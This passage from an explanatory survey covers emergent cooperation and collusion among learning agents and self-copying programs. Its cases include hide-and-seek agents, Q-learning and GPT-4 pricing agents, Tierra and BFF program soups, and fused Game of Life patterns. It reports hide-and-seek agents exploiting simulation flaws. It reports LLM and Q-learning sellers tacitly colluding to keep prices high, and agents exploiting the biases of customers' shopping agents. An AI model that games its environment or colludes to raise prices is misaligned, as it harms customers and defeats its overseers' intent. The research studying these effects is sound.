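These figures are approximate. Baker and colleagues also report that, in the standard set-up, the hiders learned to lock the ramps away after 132 million episodes, or 34 hours of training. The sequence depended on scale and variety. Agents trained with a quarter of the usual amount of data per update never reached that stage, and agents went through only two stages when the researchers removed the walls and fixed the team sizes.

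Seekers can ride a box because of a flaw in the simulation. An agent moves by applying a force to itself, and the program allows this even when the agent is standing on a box it has grabbed, so the box moves too. The researchers had expected the sequence to end with the locked ramps, and Quanta Magazine reports that they had not foreseen box riding. According to Packt Hub, a technology site, hiders also exploited the contact physics to remove ramps from the play area, and seekers launched themselves into the air by running a ramp into a wall at the right angle. OpenAI, where most of the team worked, says agents quite often find unintended uses of the environment or its physics.

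Hide-and-seek is good evidence for a limited amount of escalation, one of the four predictions in the second section. Baker and colleagues doubt that this environment has room for a seventh stage. Hide-and-seek offers less support for Turing's idea that machines sharpen each other's wits, because only a little of the agents' skill carried over to other tasks. Agents with hide-and-seek experience did somewhat better than the alternatives on three of five new tasks with the same objects. On the tasks that involved moving boxes, agents from the first stage, which had not yet used tools, did about as well as agents from later stages.

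### What a shared reward removes

Agents on the same team worked together. Hiders building a shelter often fetched one box each. Teams of two locked 25 per cent more boxes than a single hider, and teams of three locked 36 per cent more. In a variant where hiders had to protect food, they pushed the immobile seekers into a corner and walled them in with boxes. Two hiders pushed while a third followed at a distance and then brought a box, without blocking the others' way out. The researchers had expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food instead.

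This is impressive coordination, but it is weaker evidence of cooperation than anything similar between selfish agents, because members of a team always get the same reward. The payoff table in the first section shows how much this changes. Suppose A and B each receive the sum of their two payoffs:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 6 each | 5 each |
| A defects | 5 each | 2 each |

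Now A does better by cooperating whatever B does, so there is no dilemma. If B cooperates with probability q, the slope of A's payoff with respect to its own probability of cooperating is 3 − 2q, which is always positive. The gradient learners that ended in mutual defection in the third section would therefore both reach full cooperation here. A hider that takes the last box and leaves its partner exposed loses a point along with its partner. If each hider's reward depended only on whether it was hidden itself, taking the box might increase its reward.

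The agents also shared one set of network weights, so each hider's teammates were copies of itself. During training, the part of the program that estimated future rewards received information about the whole area, including what was hidden from the agents. Without this information, training stalled before the hiders learned to lock the ramps away. Sharing weights mattered less, since agents with separate weights still went through all six stages but needed more training.

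A shared reward doesn't guarantee success. In Claus and Boutilier's three-action game, agents with identical payoffs could still settle on a poor joint result. Hughes and colleagues describe another difficulty, the "lazy agent" problem. An idle agent receives the group's reward too, so the reward is a poor guide to whose actions earned it. Hide-and-seek shows that learners can overcome such difficulties when their interests coincide. Cooperation between the teams was impossible, as it was between the players in Samuel's checkers program.

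### Strangers and disruptions

Researchers still use such worlds, and *SocialJax* (2025) is a suite for evaluating agents in them. Recent work has addressed two weaknesses of the early experiments: agents mostly played with the partners they had trained with, and the rules of their worlds stayed the same.

When Baker and colleagues tested their trained agents in teams of four to six hiders, performance declined only gradually, but the added hiders were copies of the existing ones. The payoff tables for Gathering are closer to a test with strangers because they pair policies from different worlds. In the versions that were prisoner's dilemmas, a peaceful agent that met an aggressive one did worse than if it had been aggressive too.

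*Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026) introduces an agent that can cooperate with a different kind of learner without being exploited. The agent sees only its own rewards. It learns to predict how its partner will respond to each of its possible actions, and it estimates the partner's payoff by calculating what it would earn in the partner's place. It then adds a weighted version of this estimate to its own expected payoff.

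In a single round with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the agent adds its partner's estimated payoff to its own with a weight of 1. If it predicts that its partner will cooperate, cooperating is worth 3 + 3 = 6 and defecting 5 + 0 = 5. If it predicts that its partner will defect, cooperating is worth 0 + 5 = 5 and defecting 1 + 1 = 2. The agent would therefore cooperate in both cases, and a defector could exploit it indefinitely. To prevent this, the agent also learns a hostile policy, which subtracts the partner's estimated payoff instead of adding it. Defecting is then worth more in both cases, at 5 versus 0 with a predicted cooperator and 0 versus −5 with a predicted defector. The agent switches between the two policies according to a running record of how cooperative its partner has been.

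Morri and colleagues report that a single agent of this kind can lead ordinary reinforcement learners to cooperate when they would otherwise end up defecting. This works whether the agent has finished training or is still learning alongside its partner. They tested it in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two other repeated games and a small version of Cleanup.

The designers chose to give the partner's payoff a positive weight, so the result doesn't show that selfish agents become cooperative on their own. The method also requires the two agents to have the same actions and broadly the same incentives, because otherwise the agent's estimate of its partner's payoff will be wrong. It covers only pairs, so it avoids the problem described in the previous section, punishing one defector in a larger group.

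(The same paper also traces what became of rewards for fairness. Wang and colleagues used an evolutionary process in 2019 to find internal rewards that encourage altruism, instead of writing them by hand as Hughes and colleagues had done. In 2026, Demir and colleagues adapted fairness rewards to agents with unequal incentives.)

Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano (2026), in *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas*, studied disruptions in a small commons with two agents and one tree of 16 apples on an 8-by-8 grid. They compared disrupted episodes with undisturbed ones on four measures: how much each agent ate, how many apples remained, how unequal the shares were and how long agents went without food. They combined the four scores with a harmonic mean, which gives heavy weight to the lowest score. If three scores are 1 and the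 fourth is 0.25, the ordinary average is 0.81 but the harmonic mean is 0.57.

The researchers then ranked recorded episodes by this score and used the ranking to learn a reward function that favours the more resilient ones. They trained new agents on individual rewards, the learned reward or a mixture of the two. Agents trained on the mixture exhausted the tree less often and maintained their performance better when disrupted. As with the guilt and envy terms, the designers supplied the concern for the group, and these agents kept their individual rewards.

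## Pricing programs that learn to keep prices high

When agents that set prices for competing sellers cooperate, customers pay more, which makes the cooperation collusion in the sense of the first section, whereas nobody outside the game loses when simulated agents learn to share an orchard. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) tested whether learning programs would arrive at high prices without anyone telling them to. Pricing software was already common by then. They cite a sample of Amazon best-sellers in which more than a third of the vendors had automated their pricing by 2015.

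### Two sellers and their profits

In the basic version of their market, two sellers offer similar products that each cost 1 to supply. Both set their prices, p₁ and p₂, at the same moment, and seller 1 gets this share of the potential buyers:

q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / (e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1)

The final 1 stands for the option of buying nothing. Seller 1's profit is (p₁ − 1) × q₁. If each seller chooses its best price given the other's, both charge about 1.473, the competitive price. A monopolist that owned both products would charge about 1.925 for each. At these two prices, the profits per round form a prisoner's dilemma:

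| | B charges 1.925 | B charges 1.473 |
|---|---|---|
| A charges 1.925 | A gets 0.337, B gets 0.337 | A gets 0.118, B gets 0.368 |
| A charges 1.473 | A gets 0.368, B gets 0.118 | A gets 0.223, B gets 0.223 |

A smaller price cut is even more profitable. If B charges 1.925, A's best price is about 1.66, which earns it 0.412. Grim trigger can therefore sustain the monopoly price if the discount factor is at least about 0.4, by the formula in the first section.

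Buyers lose more from the monopoly price than the sellers gain. The monopoly price is 31 per cent higher than the competitive price, and it reduces the share of potential buyers who buy from 94 to 73 per cent. By the standard measure of consumer benefit for this kind of demand, buyers lose about 0.39 per round, while the two sellers together gain 0.23.

Calvano and colleagues measure how far sellers have moved from competition towards monopoly by the profit gain:

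profit gain = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

This measure is 0 if the sellers compete fully and 1 if they do as well as a monopolist. In this market, profit per seller is 0.223 under full competition and 0.337 at the monopoly level, so an average profit of 0.320 gives (0.320 − 0.223)/(0.337 − 0.223), or about 0.85.

### What the Q-learning sellers did

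Each seller was a Q-learner, as described in the third section. It could choose among 15 prices from 1.43 to 1.97 and stored only the two prices from the previous round, so its table held 3,375 estimates, one for each price in each of 225 situations. The sellers chose at random at first, then did so less and less often. In the version that Calvano and colleagues examined most closely, the chance of a random choice was 67 per cent after 100,000 rounds and 2 per cent after a million. The discount factor was 0.95. The sellers had no information about demand and no way to communicate.

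The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of settings. A session ended when neither seller's preferred price in any situation had changed for 100,000 rounds in a row. Sessions usually lasted between 400,000 and several million rounds.

The average profit gain was 85 per cent, and it stayed between 70 and 90 per cent across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration speed. It fell to 64 per cent with three sellers and 56 per cent with four, so collusion weakened in larger groups but didn't disappear. Sellers that gave less weight to future profits competed harder. At a discount factor of 0.35, the gain was only 16 per cent, little more than the 12 per cent or so that sellers would gain by rounding the competitive price up to the next available one.

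To find out what kept prices high, Calvano and colleagues let the sellers settle on prices, then forced one of them to cut its price for a single round. The other seller cut its own price in the next round, and both then returned to roughly their earlier prices, in most cases within five to seven rounds. For example, if both had been charging 1.78, the other seller dropped its price to about 1.54 however large the forced cut was. The forced cut reduced the first seller's discounted profits by 3 to 4 per cent on average and was unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases.

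This looks like punishment followed by forgiveness. The response was most striking after small cuts. After a forced cut from 1.78 to 1.74, both sellers dropped their prices to about 1.55 before raising them again. Prices that were simply drifting back to their resting point would not first move further away, so Calvano and colleagues took the extra drop as a sign of real punishment. They also found that in about half the sessions, each seller's policy was a best reply to the other's at the prices they actually charged.

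### Punishment or poor exploration

Many economists reserve the word "collusion" for high prices that sellers sustain by rewarding and punishing each other. By that definition, two sellers are not colluding if they charge high prices because neither has discovered that undercutting is profitable. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, call such cases "spurious" and cases where sellers have learned to punish each other "genuine".

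Spurious collusion does occur. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes obtained high prices from Q-learners that had no memory and so could not punish anyone. The programs started with profit estimates far above what any price could earn. Whenever a program tried a price, it earned less than estimated and lowered that estimate, which led it to try another price. This continued until the estimates matched what the programs were earning, and after that nothing made them test undercutting again. The memoryless Q-learners in the third section got stuck in cooperation in a similar way.

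Calvano and colleagues replied by comparing this method with their random exploration, in a market where the product cost 1 and the monopoly price was 2. Without memory, the sellers that explored at random almost always ended up charging about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost, while those with the inflated estimates ended up charging well above it. When the sellers could remember the last round, those that explored at random charged competitive prices if they were impatient and earned more than 80 per cent of monopoly profits if they were patient. Those with inflated estimates charged high prices even when they hardly valued future profits.

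The dependence on patience is good evidence that poor exploration does not fully explain the original result. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (2026) reports the same dependence in a new run of the same algorithm, where a profit-based collusion index rose from 0.20 at a discount factor of 0.1 to 0.65 at 0.95.

But exploration also matters. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) lists three conditions from earlier work that favour spurious collusion: little exploration, programs that revise only the estimate for the action they took, and sellers that often choose the same price. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that Q-learning sellers can lock in high prices once experimentation ends, and classes this as spurious. A program that revised all its estimates after each round could avoid the problem, because it would calculate what undercutting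 would have earned. But that calculation requires information about demand that Calvano and colleagues' sellers did not have.

Epivent and Lambin raised a different objection, that in the same market a forced price *increase* also leads the other seller to cut its price, even though a higher price gives that seller nothing to punish. Calvano and colleagues answered that grim trigger can also respond to any departure from the agreed price, but they admitted the behaviour was puzzling.

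### The tests of 2026

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs of sellers and found the same high prices and the same response to a forced price cut. They then switched off all learning and exploration and tested the finished policies in other ways.

With fixed policies, a pair's last two prices determine its next two, so its path through the 225 possible situations must eventually repeat. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs, every starting point led to the same prices or the same cycle of prices. These pairs return to high prices after any disturbance, so their return after a price cut does not show that they were responding specifically to the cut. Calvano and colleagues had noticed the same pattern in 92 per cent of their sessions but interpreted it as a robust way of restarting cooperation.

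Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also placed each seller opposite a scripted opponent that started at a cooperative price and followed grim trigger, meaning it would stop cooperating permanently once undercut. Of the 2,048 sellers, 77 per cent undercut it within four rounds. If these sellers had learned that undercutting brings punishment, they had learned it only about their training partner.

Then the researchers paired sellers from different training runs. The average price fell from about 1.78 to about 1.53, not far above the competitive price. In 2020, Calvano and colleagues had seen the profit gain drop from 85 to about 20 per cent when they changed the pairs. But they let the sellers keep learning, and the new pairs recovered most of the gain in less than a tenth of the original training time.

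In the last test, a seller that cut its price for one round and then returned to its learned policy lost money in 92 per cent of pairs, much as Calvano and colleagues had found. But a seller that could calculate its best plan against its partner's fixed policy, and was free to keep deviating, would earn 17.5 per cent more on average. The gain was still 10.4 per cent in five pairs that the researchers trained until their policies were stable, as in the original study. The researchers think Calvano and colleagues found so many best replies because the original study considered only single price changes.

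A learned response makes the simplest form of undercutting unprofitable, but it would not stop a seller that planned further ahead. Prices stay high in these pairs partly because neither seller tries the more profitable plans once exploration has ended. This evidence covers one kind of learner in one market, and more advanced programs might learn to punish undercutting properly. The researchers also wrote policies by hand that punished undercutting with the same table and one-round memory, so the table does not prevent punishment.

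The definitions in the first section depend only on actions and payoffs, so the pairs collude whichever mechanism is at work. Each seller gives up profit it could take at its partner's expense, both earn more than they would under competition, and customers are worse off. The mechanism matters more for choosing a remedy. Changing a program's partner would disrupt a convention between two particular sellers, at least until the programs relearn, but a program with a general rule for punishing undercutters would apply it in every market.

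### High prices without threats

Even sellers that optimise well can keep prices high without punishing each other. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) proves this for a market in which one seller commits to a learning program and the other then chooses its prices with that program in place. The first seller's program has a "no-regret" guarantee, meaning that over time it earns at least about as much per round as the best single price would have.

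Suppose the product costs nothing to supply, prices go up to 1 in steps of 0.01, and a single buyer always buys from the cheaper seller. Whatever seller A does, seller B charges 0.40 in half the rounds and 1.00 in the others, chosen at random. A can charge 0.39 and win every round, earning 0.39 each time, or charge 0.99 and win half the rounds, earning 0.495 on average. So a no-regret program learns to charge about 0.99. B sells at 0.40 in the other rounds and earns 0.20 on average. The buyer pays 0.695 on average, while competition would bring the price close to zero.

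B cannot be threatening A here, because its prices don't respond to anything. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues show that both sellers earn at least a constant fraction of monopoly revenue if B does no worse than it would by pricing at random. The fraction they can prove is small, but their numerical results suggest the actual fraction is about 0.74. If A's program meets a stricter version of the guarantee, B also has a fixed mixture of prices that gives neither seller a reason to switch programs.

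A's program would lower its price if B undercut it for long enough, which is arguably an implicit threat. But any competent learner would do the same, so a law against threats could hardly forbid it. The result also depends on the sellers using different kinds of program. When both use one of several common no-regret methods in this simple market, prices converge to the competitive level.

### German petrol stations

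Real sellers can't afford millions of trial rounds at bad prices. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) describes the exploration phase in these simulations as a kind of "costless pre-game". It is also unclear how many firms use such programs. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) finds no evidence that Q-learning is widespread in pricing, although *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) cites a survey in which 27 per cent of companies selling repricing software describe their algorithms as self-learning.

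The best-known field evidence comes from *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024), a study of petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. No public record shows which stations adopted it, so the researchers looked for sudden, lasting changes in how each station set its prices, of the kind the software would cause. Most of these changes occurred around the time the software became available.

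Managers who buy new software may also be better at raising profits in other ways, so comparing adopters with other stations could mislead. The researchers therefore used whether the headquarters of a station's brand had adopted the software as an instrument. Adoption by headquarters makes a station more likely to adopt but should have little to do with conditions at that station, so any change in margins that follows it is more likely to come from the software.

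Adopting the software raised margins only at stations that had competitors. According to the 2020 working paper by Assad and colleagues, margins in areas with exactly two stations did not change if only one adopted it but rose by 28 per cent if both did. If the software simply helped a station understand its customers better, stations without competitors would probably have benefited too.

The increase was gradual, taking a couple of years according to *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026). That pace would fit programs that slowly learn to avoid competition. But the researchers inferred adoption from prices and did not observe the programs, so they cannot tell whether the software learned to punish, failed to explore, or followed a rule someone had written. Two of them, Clark and Ershov, conclude that adoption "may have softened competition".

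### Language models as sellers

A language model needs no training period in the market. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two copies of GPT-4 into the market that Calvano and colleagues had used. Each session lasted only 300 rounds. In every round, each model received its costs, the last 100 rounds of prices, its own sales and profits, and its own notes from the previous round. It did not receive the demand formula, and its instructions did not mention that its competitor was a program. The models could communicate only through their prices.

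Both models were told to maximise long-run profit, and nothing in their instructions suggested collusion. Fish and colleagues tried two versions of the instructions, with 21 sessions each. In the first, they repeated that the model should not undermine profitability. In the second, they encouraged it to explore more aggressively and pointed out that pricing below the competitor usually sells more. Prices ended above the competitive level with both versions, but they were much higher with the first, and the sellers' profits came close to those of a monopolist. A company could easily write an instruction like the first without meaning to raise its competitors' prices.

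Fish and colleagues used the models' notes to investigate the cause. Only 239 of about 88,000 sentences mentioned a price war, but 221 of those were about avoiding one. To test whether such sentences affected prices, the researchers rewound sessions to an early round and replaced a model's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The model then charged substantially more. During play, the models also responded to low prices with low prices and to high prices with high ones, and this response faded over several rounds.

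This is stronger evidence about the role of expected retaliation than a forced price cut, because the researchers changed the expectation itself. But it is weaker evidence that the models *learned* to collude in the market, since their weights never changed and a model trained on a great deal of text about business may already predict that undercutting will end badly. Fish and colleagues say nobody yet knows what in a model's training makes it avoid price wars. They found similar results with differing products, with different pricing programs in the same market, and with GPT-5.2, a much newer model.

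Later experiments show that collusion between language models depends heavily on their instructions and on the differences between them. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), pairs of equally patient models kept prices high, and differences between the agents generally weakened collusion. A difference in model size alone did not weaken it and sometimes strengthened it, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed. Plainly instructing the models not to collude lowered prices to between 1.03 and 1.05, close to the cost of 1 and below the level at which selfish sellers would normally settle. A Q-learner cannot be given a comparable instruction, so language models are easier to correct, but firms that profit from high prices would have to choose to include the instruction.

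High prices are also not the only form that collusion can take. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which language models acted as firms that decided how much of several goods to produce. They divided the market between them, each specialising in certain goods, without exchanging any messages. It also cites work on platforms and sellers that independently learned to exploit the biases of customers' AI shopping agents. (A later section describes Claude agents that matched each other's prices.)

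### The legal position

Competition law mostly targets agreements between firms, and programs that arrive at high prices independently make no agreement. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues note that US courts have read the Sherman Act, the main federal law against price fixing, as requiring an express agreement through overt communication. On that reading, firms whose programs collude by themselves may not be liable, even if customers pay as much as they would to a cartel. In a 2026 speech quoted by Fish and colleagues, Daniel Glad of the Justice Department nevertheless said that a company has no serious antitrust compliance programme if nobody understands how its pricing technology works, and that "'The model did it' is not compliance." His remarks concern companies' duties and do not extend the law to high prices without an agreement. In 2020, Calvano and colleagues suggested that authorities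 could obtain suspect programs and test them in a simulated market, which is impossible with human managers. Such a test would have to include the competitors' programs, since programs that collude with their usual rivals may compete with unfamiliar ones.

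## Self-copying programs and specialised agents that come to depend on each other

In a mutualism, each partner does worse without the other. The pricing programs in the previous section colluded, but they were not mutualists, because each would have earned more without its rival. Researchers have looked for mutualism mostly among programs that copy themselves and compete for space, and less often among agents that learn from reward.

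### Barricelli's numbers

Barricelli ran his experiments on the computer of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, whose 5 kilobytes of memory had room for a row of 512 cells. Each cell is empty or holds a whole number, which he called a gene. According to Ashford and colleagues, who have rebuilt the system, in each generation a number n copies itself n cells to the right, or to the left if n is negative, and leaves its old cell. If the target cell already held a number m, n also copies itself m cells from where it started. This continues until n reaches an empty cell or one it has already copied itself into. When different numbers arrive in the same cell, a rule that Barricelli called a norm determines the result. Under the simplest norm both numbers vanish, while other norms leave a mutated number, such as their sum.

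A number that lands on an empty cell therefore only moves. To multiply, it has to land on another number. One of Barricelli's patterns, 5 −3 1 −3, an empty cell, then −3 1, develops like this in an otherwise empty row:

```
start          .  .  .  .  .  .  5 -3  1 -3  . -3  1  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
generation 1   .  .  .  5 -3  1 -3  . -3  1  .  5 -3  1 -3  .  .  .  .  .
generation 2   5 -3  1 -3  . -3  1  .  5 -3  1 -3  . -3  1  .  5  .  . -3
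```

In the first step, the 5 lands on the −3 five cells to its right, so a second copy of the 5 appears three cells to the left of where it started. The same rule applies to the other numbers. After one generation the row contains the whole pattern and the first four numbers of another, and after two generations, two whole patterns and two stray numbers. If the row starts with only the first four numbers (5 −3 1 −3), they scatter and do not form the pattern in the next three generations.

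Barricelli called this interaction symbiosis and the patterns symbioorganisms. They pass the separation test from the first section, because the numbers can multiply only together. But this dependence comes from the copying rule, under which no number could multiply without landing on another. The runs therefore show which combinations succeed, but can't show self-sufficient entities becoming dependent. The same problem affects Barricelli's larger claim that copying and mutation could not have started evolution without symbiosis, because the rules of his system make that true by construction.

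He also reported patterns that exchanged segments and patterns that repaired themselves after damage. Ashford and colleagues point out, however, that he lacked the computing power to check such claims rigorously. In one experiment, two patterns competing for the same place played a board game called TacTix, and each pattern's numbers encoded how it played. The winner reproduced, and play improved over the generations.

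Barricelli's larger worlds stopped developing when he left them alone. One simple symbioorganism took over the row and the world began to repeat itself, which he called "organized homogeneity". He reported that he could prevent this by using different norms in different parts of the row, or by exchanging segments between worlds that ran in parallel.

### Tierra

In 1991, Thomas Ray, a biologist at the University of Delaware, introduced Tierra, a system in which programs occupy the memory of a simulated computer and compete for space and processor time. He started with a program that could already copy itself without help, and random errors produced variants of it.

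Ray (1995) describes the ancestor, a program of 80 instructions. It finds its own beginning and end, reserves space for a daughter program, copies itself there, separates from the daughter and starts again. Forty-eight of the instructions do nothing when they run. They form twelve labels of four instructions each, which mark places such as the start of the copying procedure. To jump to one of these places, a program searches memory for the matching label, and the search can continue past the program's own end.

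This made parasites possible. A program that has lost its copying procedure cannot reproduce alone, but if a complete program lies nearby, the search for the missing label finds the neighbour's procedure, and the shorter program uses it to copy itself. The shorter program has fewer instructions to copy, so it reproduces faster than its host. In the University of Delaware Messenger, Ray mentions parasites that cause their hosts no harm, which would be commensals by the definitions in the first section. They still take up memory that the hosts' offspring could have used, so they probably do a small amount of harm.

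Hosts immune to the parasites evolved next, followed by hyper-parasites, which exploited the parasites by capturing their processor time. Communities of nearly identical hyper-parasites then gave rise to what Ray called social programs. A social program can copy itself only if a similar program lies just before it in memory. According to Ray, such neighbours catch each other's jumps and pass them on.

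The social programs' advantage seems to have been their smaller size. They were about 61 instructions long, 24 per cent shorter than the ancestor, partly because they had shortened their labels from four instructions to three. If they kept all twelve labels, this would account for 12 of the 19 instructions saved. There are only eight possible three-instruction labels, so jumps are more likely to land in the wrong place, and it helps to have a neighbour that catches them.

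This is the clearest case so far of self-sufficient programs coming to depend on other programs. The ancestor could copy itself without help, but its social descendants needed each other to copy themselves, a change nobody had designed. The programs in these groups were alike, however, so they were not symbiotic in de Bary's sense. Tierra produced both lasting relationships between unlike programs and mutual dependence, but no pair of programs had both.

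The social programs also had parasites. A new type sat between two neighbouring programs and intercepted a jump from one to the other. It kept control just long enough to give the social programs a false location and size for their own code, so they copied the intruder instead of themselves.

### Programs that start as noise

*Computational Life* (2024), by Agüera y Arcas, Evans and colleagues, removed the ancestor. The experiment starts with a "soup" of random strings of 64 bytes and repeats four steps:

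1. Pick two strings at random and join them into one of 128 bytes.
2. Run the result as a program in BFF, a language with only a few instructions, in which most bytes do nothing.
3. Split the string in the middle.
4. Return both halves to the soup.

The instructions can change bytes and copy them from one place on the string to another, so a running program can rewrite both itself and its partner. Although no step rewards copying, self-copying programs took over the soup in 40 per cent of 1,000 runs. The researchers detected a takeover by compressing the soup, since a file full of copies compresses much more than a random one.

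*Computational Life* attributes takeovers by self-copiers mainly to programs interacting and modifying themselves. To test whether a self-copier was instead present by chance at the start or produced by random mutation, the researchers ran the experiment briefly, repeated it from a fixed starting soup, and switched off mutation. Takeovers still occurred without mutation. The choice of language also matters. In SUBLEQ, which has a single instruction, self-copiers are possible, but none arose.

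Some of the same researchers, including Agüera y Arcas, have since weakened this explanation. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, built a detector that finds a self-copier as soon as it appears, even if it dies out before taking over. The detector runs a program beside random noise, then runs the resulting copy beside new noise, and so on for five rounds. It repeats this with different noise and checks how many of the 64 bytes come through reliably, with 48 as the pass mark. The researchers then compared the soup with simply generating random programs:

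| How the programs arise | Average number tested before the first self-copier |
|---|---|
| Joining, running and splitting | 5,000,000 |
| Random bytes, all equally likely | 29,000,000 |
| Random bytes, in the proportions the soup writes shortly before a takeover | 1,700,000 |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the number 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

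(The number 64 helps because it can set the reading and writing positions exactly one program apart, so that each byte goes to the same place in the partner.)

Interaction finds self-copiers about six times faster than uniform random sampling, but random sampling with a better mixture of bytes is faster still. People who already knew what a self-copier needs chose the mixture in the last row, but making half the bytes instructions takes hardly any insight. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) also cites Koza's earlier observation that random search can find self-copying programs in the language Lisp.

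Knierim and colleagues also tested whether self-copiers have to form by merging smaller pieces. They defined a merger as an operation that copies a sequence of bytes which no earlier operation had copied together. Mergers can build on earlier mergers, and the researchers cancelled any interaction that exceeded a set number of levels. Self-copiers still appeared with a limit of two levels, though somewhat later. Even when the researchers blocked all copying, so that programs could only raise or lower single bytes, a self-copier appeared within 50 million rounds in 40 per cent of runs.

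When merging was limited, however, the self-copiers did not take over the soup. Merging may help them spread. Alternatively, the limit may cancel some of their own copying, because a mutated self-copier joins bytes in a new way the first time it copies itself.

A self-copier writes itself over its partner's half of the string, and little or nothing of the partner survives, so their relationship isn't a symbiosis either. Any symbiosis in these soups has to be between the pieces that came together earlier.

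### Fused patterns in the Game of Life

In *Evolution of Symbiosis in the Game of Life*, Turney (2022) measured how separation affects the partners. John Conway's Game of Life runs on a grid of live and dead cells. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a live cell survives if two or three are. In Turney's version, two starting patterns of different colours compete. Each new cell takes the colour of most of its live neighbours, and the pattern that grows more wins.

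A population of 200 random patterns evolves through mutation, crossover and selection for 100 generations. About once per generation, the program places two patterns side by side and fuses them, and from then on they compete and reproduce as a single unit. By the end, most members of the population had two to four partners. In earlier work, Turney found that populations improved more when fusion was possible.

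To test whether a partner benefits, Turney let it grow alone and compared the result with its growth inside the fused pattern, giving it partial credit for cells it had helped to create. One pattern with three partners gave these results:

| Partner | Growth inside | Growth alone |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 4.33 | 3 |
| Middle | 7 | 50 |
| Right | 9.33 | 79 |

Only the left partner gains from the association, and the other two would grow far more without it. Turney counts a fused pattern as mutualistic only if every partner grows more inside it than it would alone. He also looked for management, where exactly one partner plays the leading role in most of the cells it creates with others, and for interaction, where every partner creates more cells with others than by itself.

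Over 40 runs, the share of fused patterns with interaction rose by about 0.19 percentage points per generation, and the share with management rose by about 0.05. The estimate for mutualism was 0.02, with a margin of error that included zero. All three rose clearly in generations 50 to 100, when mutualism gained about 0.09 points per generation. Turney prefers this later period because the early generations were noisy, but it is a weaker test if he chose it after seeing the curves.

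The evidence for mutualism is modest and comes from partners that the program had already fused, whether or not either benefited. After fusion, a partner could not leave or reproduce alone, so selection acted against anything that harmed the whole. This resembles the shared reward in hide-and-seek, which removed the social dilemma within a team. The experiment is therefore evidence of how partners change once they share the same fate, but not of whether independent agents would enter such an arrangement.

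### Specialists in different foods

Agents that learn from rewards can also become useful to each other by specialising. In the Cleanup experiments in an earlier section, some agents did most of the cleaning, but only after their designers added a penalty for inequality. *Malthusian Reinforcement Learning* (Leibo, Perolat and colleagues, 2019) used population pressure instead.

The agents belong to species and live on separate islands. All members of a species share one neural network, which learns from the experience of every member on every island. After each episode, more of a species' members go to the islands where they earned high rewards, and fewer go to the others. Success therefore makes an island more crowded, and a policy that worked for a few agents may stop working when there are many. The total number of agents stays at 960.

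In a game called Allelopathy, agents eat two types of shrub, each of which suppresses the other's growth nearby. An agent's reward rises as it keeps eating the same type and falls back to 1 when it switches. If the reward rises by 1 each time, ten shrubs of one type are worth 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 points, while ten shrubs of alternating types are worth only 10. An agent therefore earns more reward by specialising. It also benefits from neighbours that specialise in the other type, because they clear away the shrubs that suppress the ones it eats.

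Leibo and colleagues found that populations of four species collected more reward than populations of a single species, both in total and per agent. A single species can also divide the work, but its one network has to learn both specialities and a rule for which one each agent follows. When each species has its own network, a small initial preference is enough to start specialisation. If one species eats slightly more type A food, type B becomes more plentiful, which gives another species a reason to specialise in B. This in turn makes type A more rewarding for the first species.

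In a second version, type A shrubs were more common but yielded at most 8 points each, while type B shrubs yielded up to 250. Specialists in B were clearly better off, but both kinds of specialist still benefited from the other's presence, and the four-species populations again did better.

Two such specialists on an island are good candidates for mutualism under the broad definition. They differ, live together for a long time, and the rules of the game imply that both benefit. They do not need to cooperate in the sense of giving something up, because an agent helps its neighbours by eating the food that earns it the most.

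The comparison between four species and one shows that a varied population does better than a uniform one. But Leibo and colleagues did not run a separation test, which would mean removing the specialists in A and measuring how the specialists in B fared after time to adapt. Any dependence would also be on the job an agent does rather than on a particular partner, because any other agent that ate the same shrubs would be just as useful.

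### Neighbours that stay put

*Dilution, Diffusion and Symbiosis in the Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma with Reinforcement Learning* (Mangold, Fernandes and Vainstein, 2025) reports mutualism among learning agents in a social dilemma. The agents occupy some squares of a 100-by-100 grid, and each plays with up to four neighbours. For each neighbour, an agent gets 1 point if both cooperate, 1.4 if it defects while the neighbour cooperates, and nothing otherwise.

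In one version, an agent can either copy the move of its most successful neighbour or try to go to an empty square. These Q-learners do not choose directly between cooperating and defecting. Cooperation died out under most conditions. A cooperator that copies its most successful neighbour can easily become a defector. Suppose a cooperator earns 2 points from two cooperating neighbours. If a defector moves in beside it and is also next to another cooperator, the defector earns 2.8, and the first cooperator may copy it.

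The researchers then added a third action, persist, which keeps an agent's current move and place. Cooperation now survived in some conditions where it had previously died out, especially when agents moved slowly and slightly less than 59 per cent of the squares were occupied. Snapshots of the grid showed clusters of cooperators in which persisting agents surrounded copying ones. Mangold and colleagues call this mutualistic symbiosis. They say the persisting agents shield the copying agents from defectors and, in return, earn more inside a cluster than they would alone or next to a defector.

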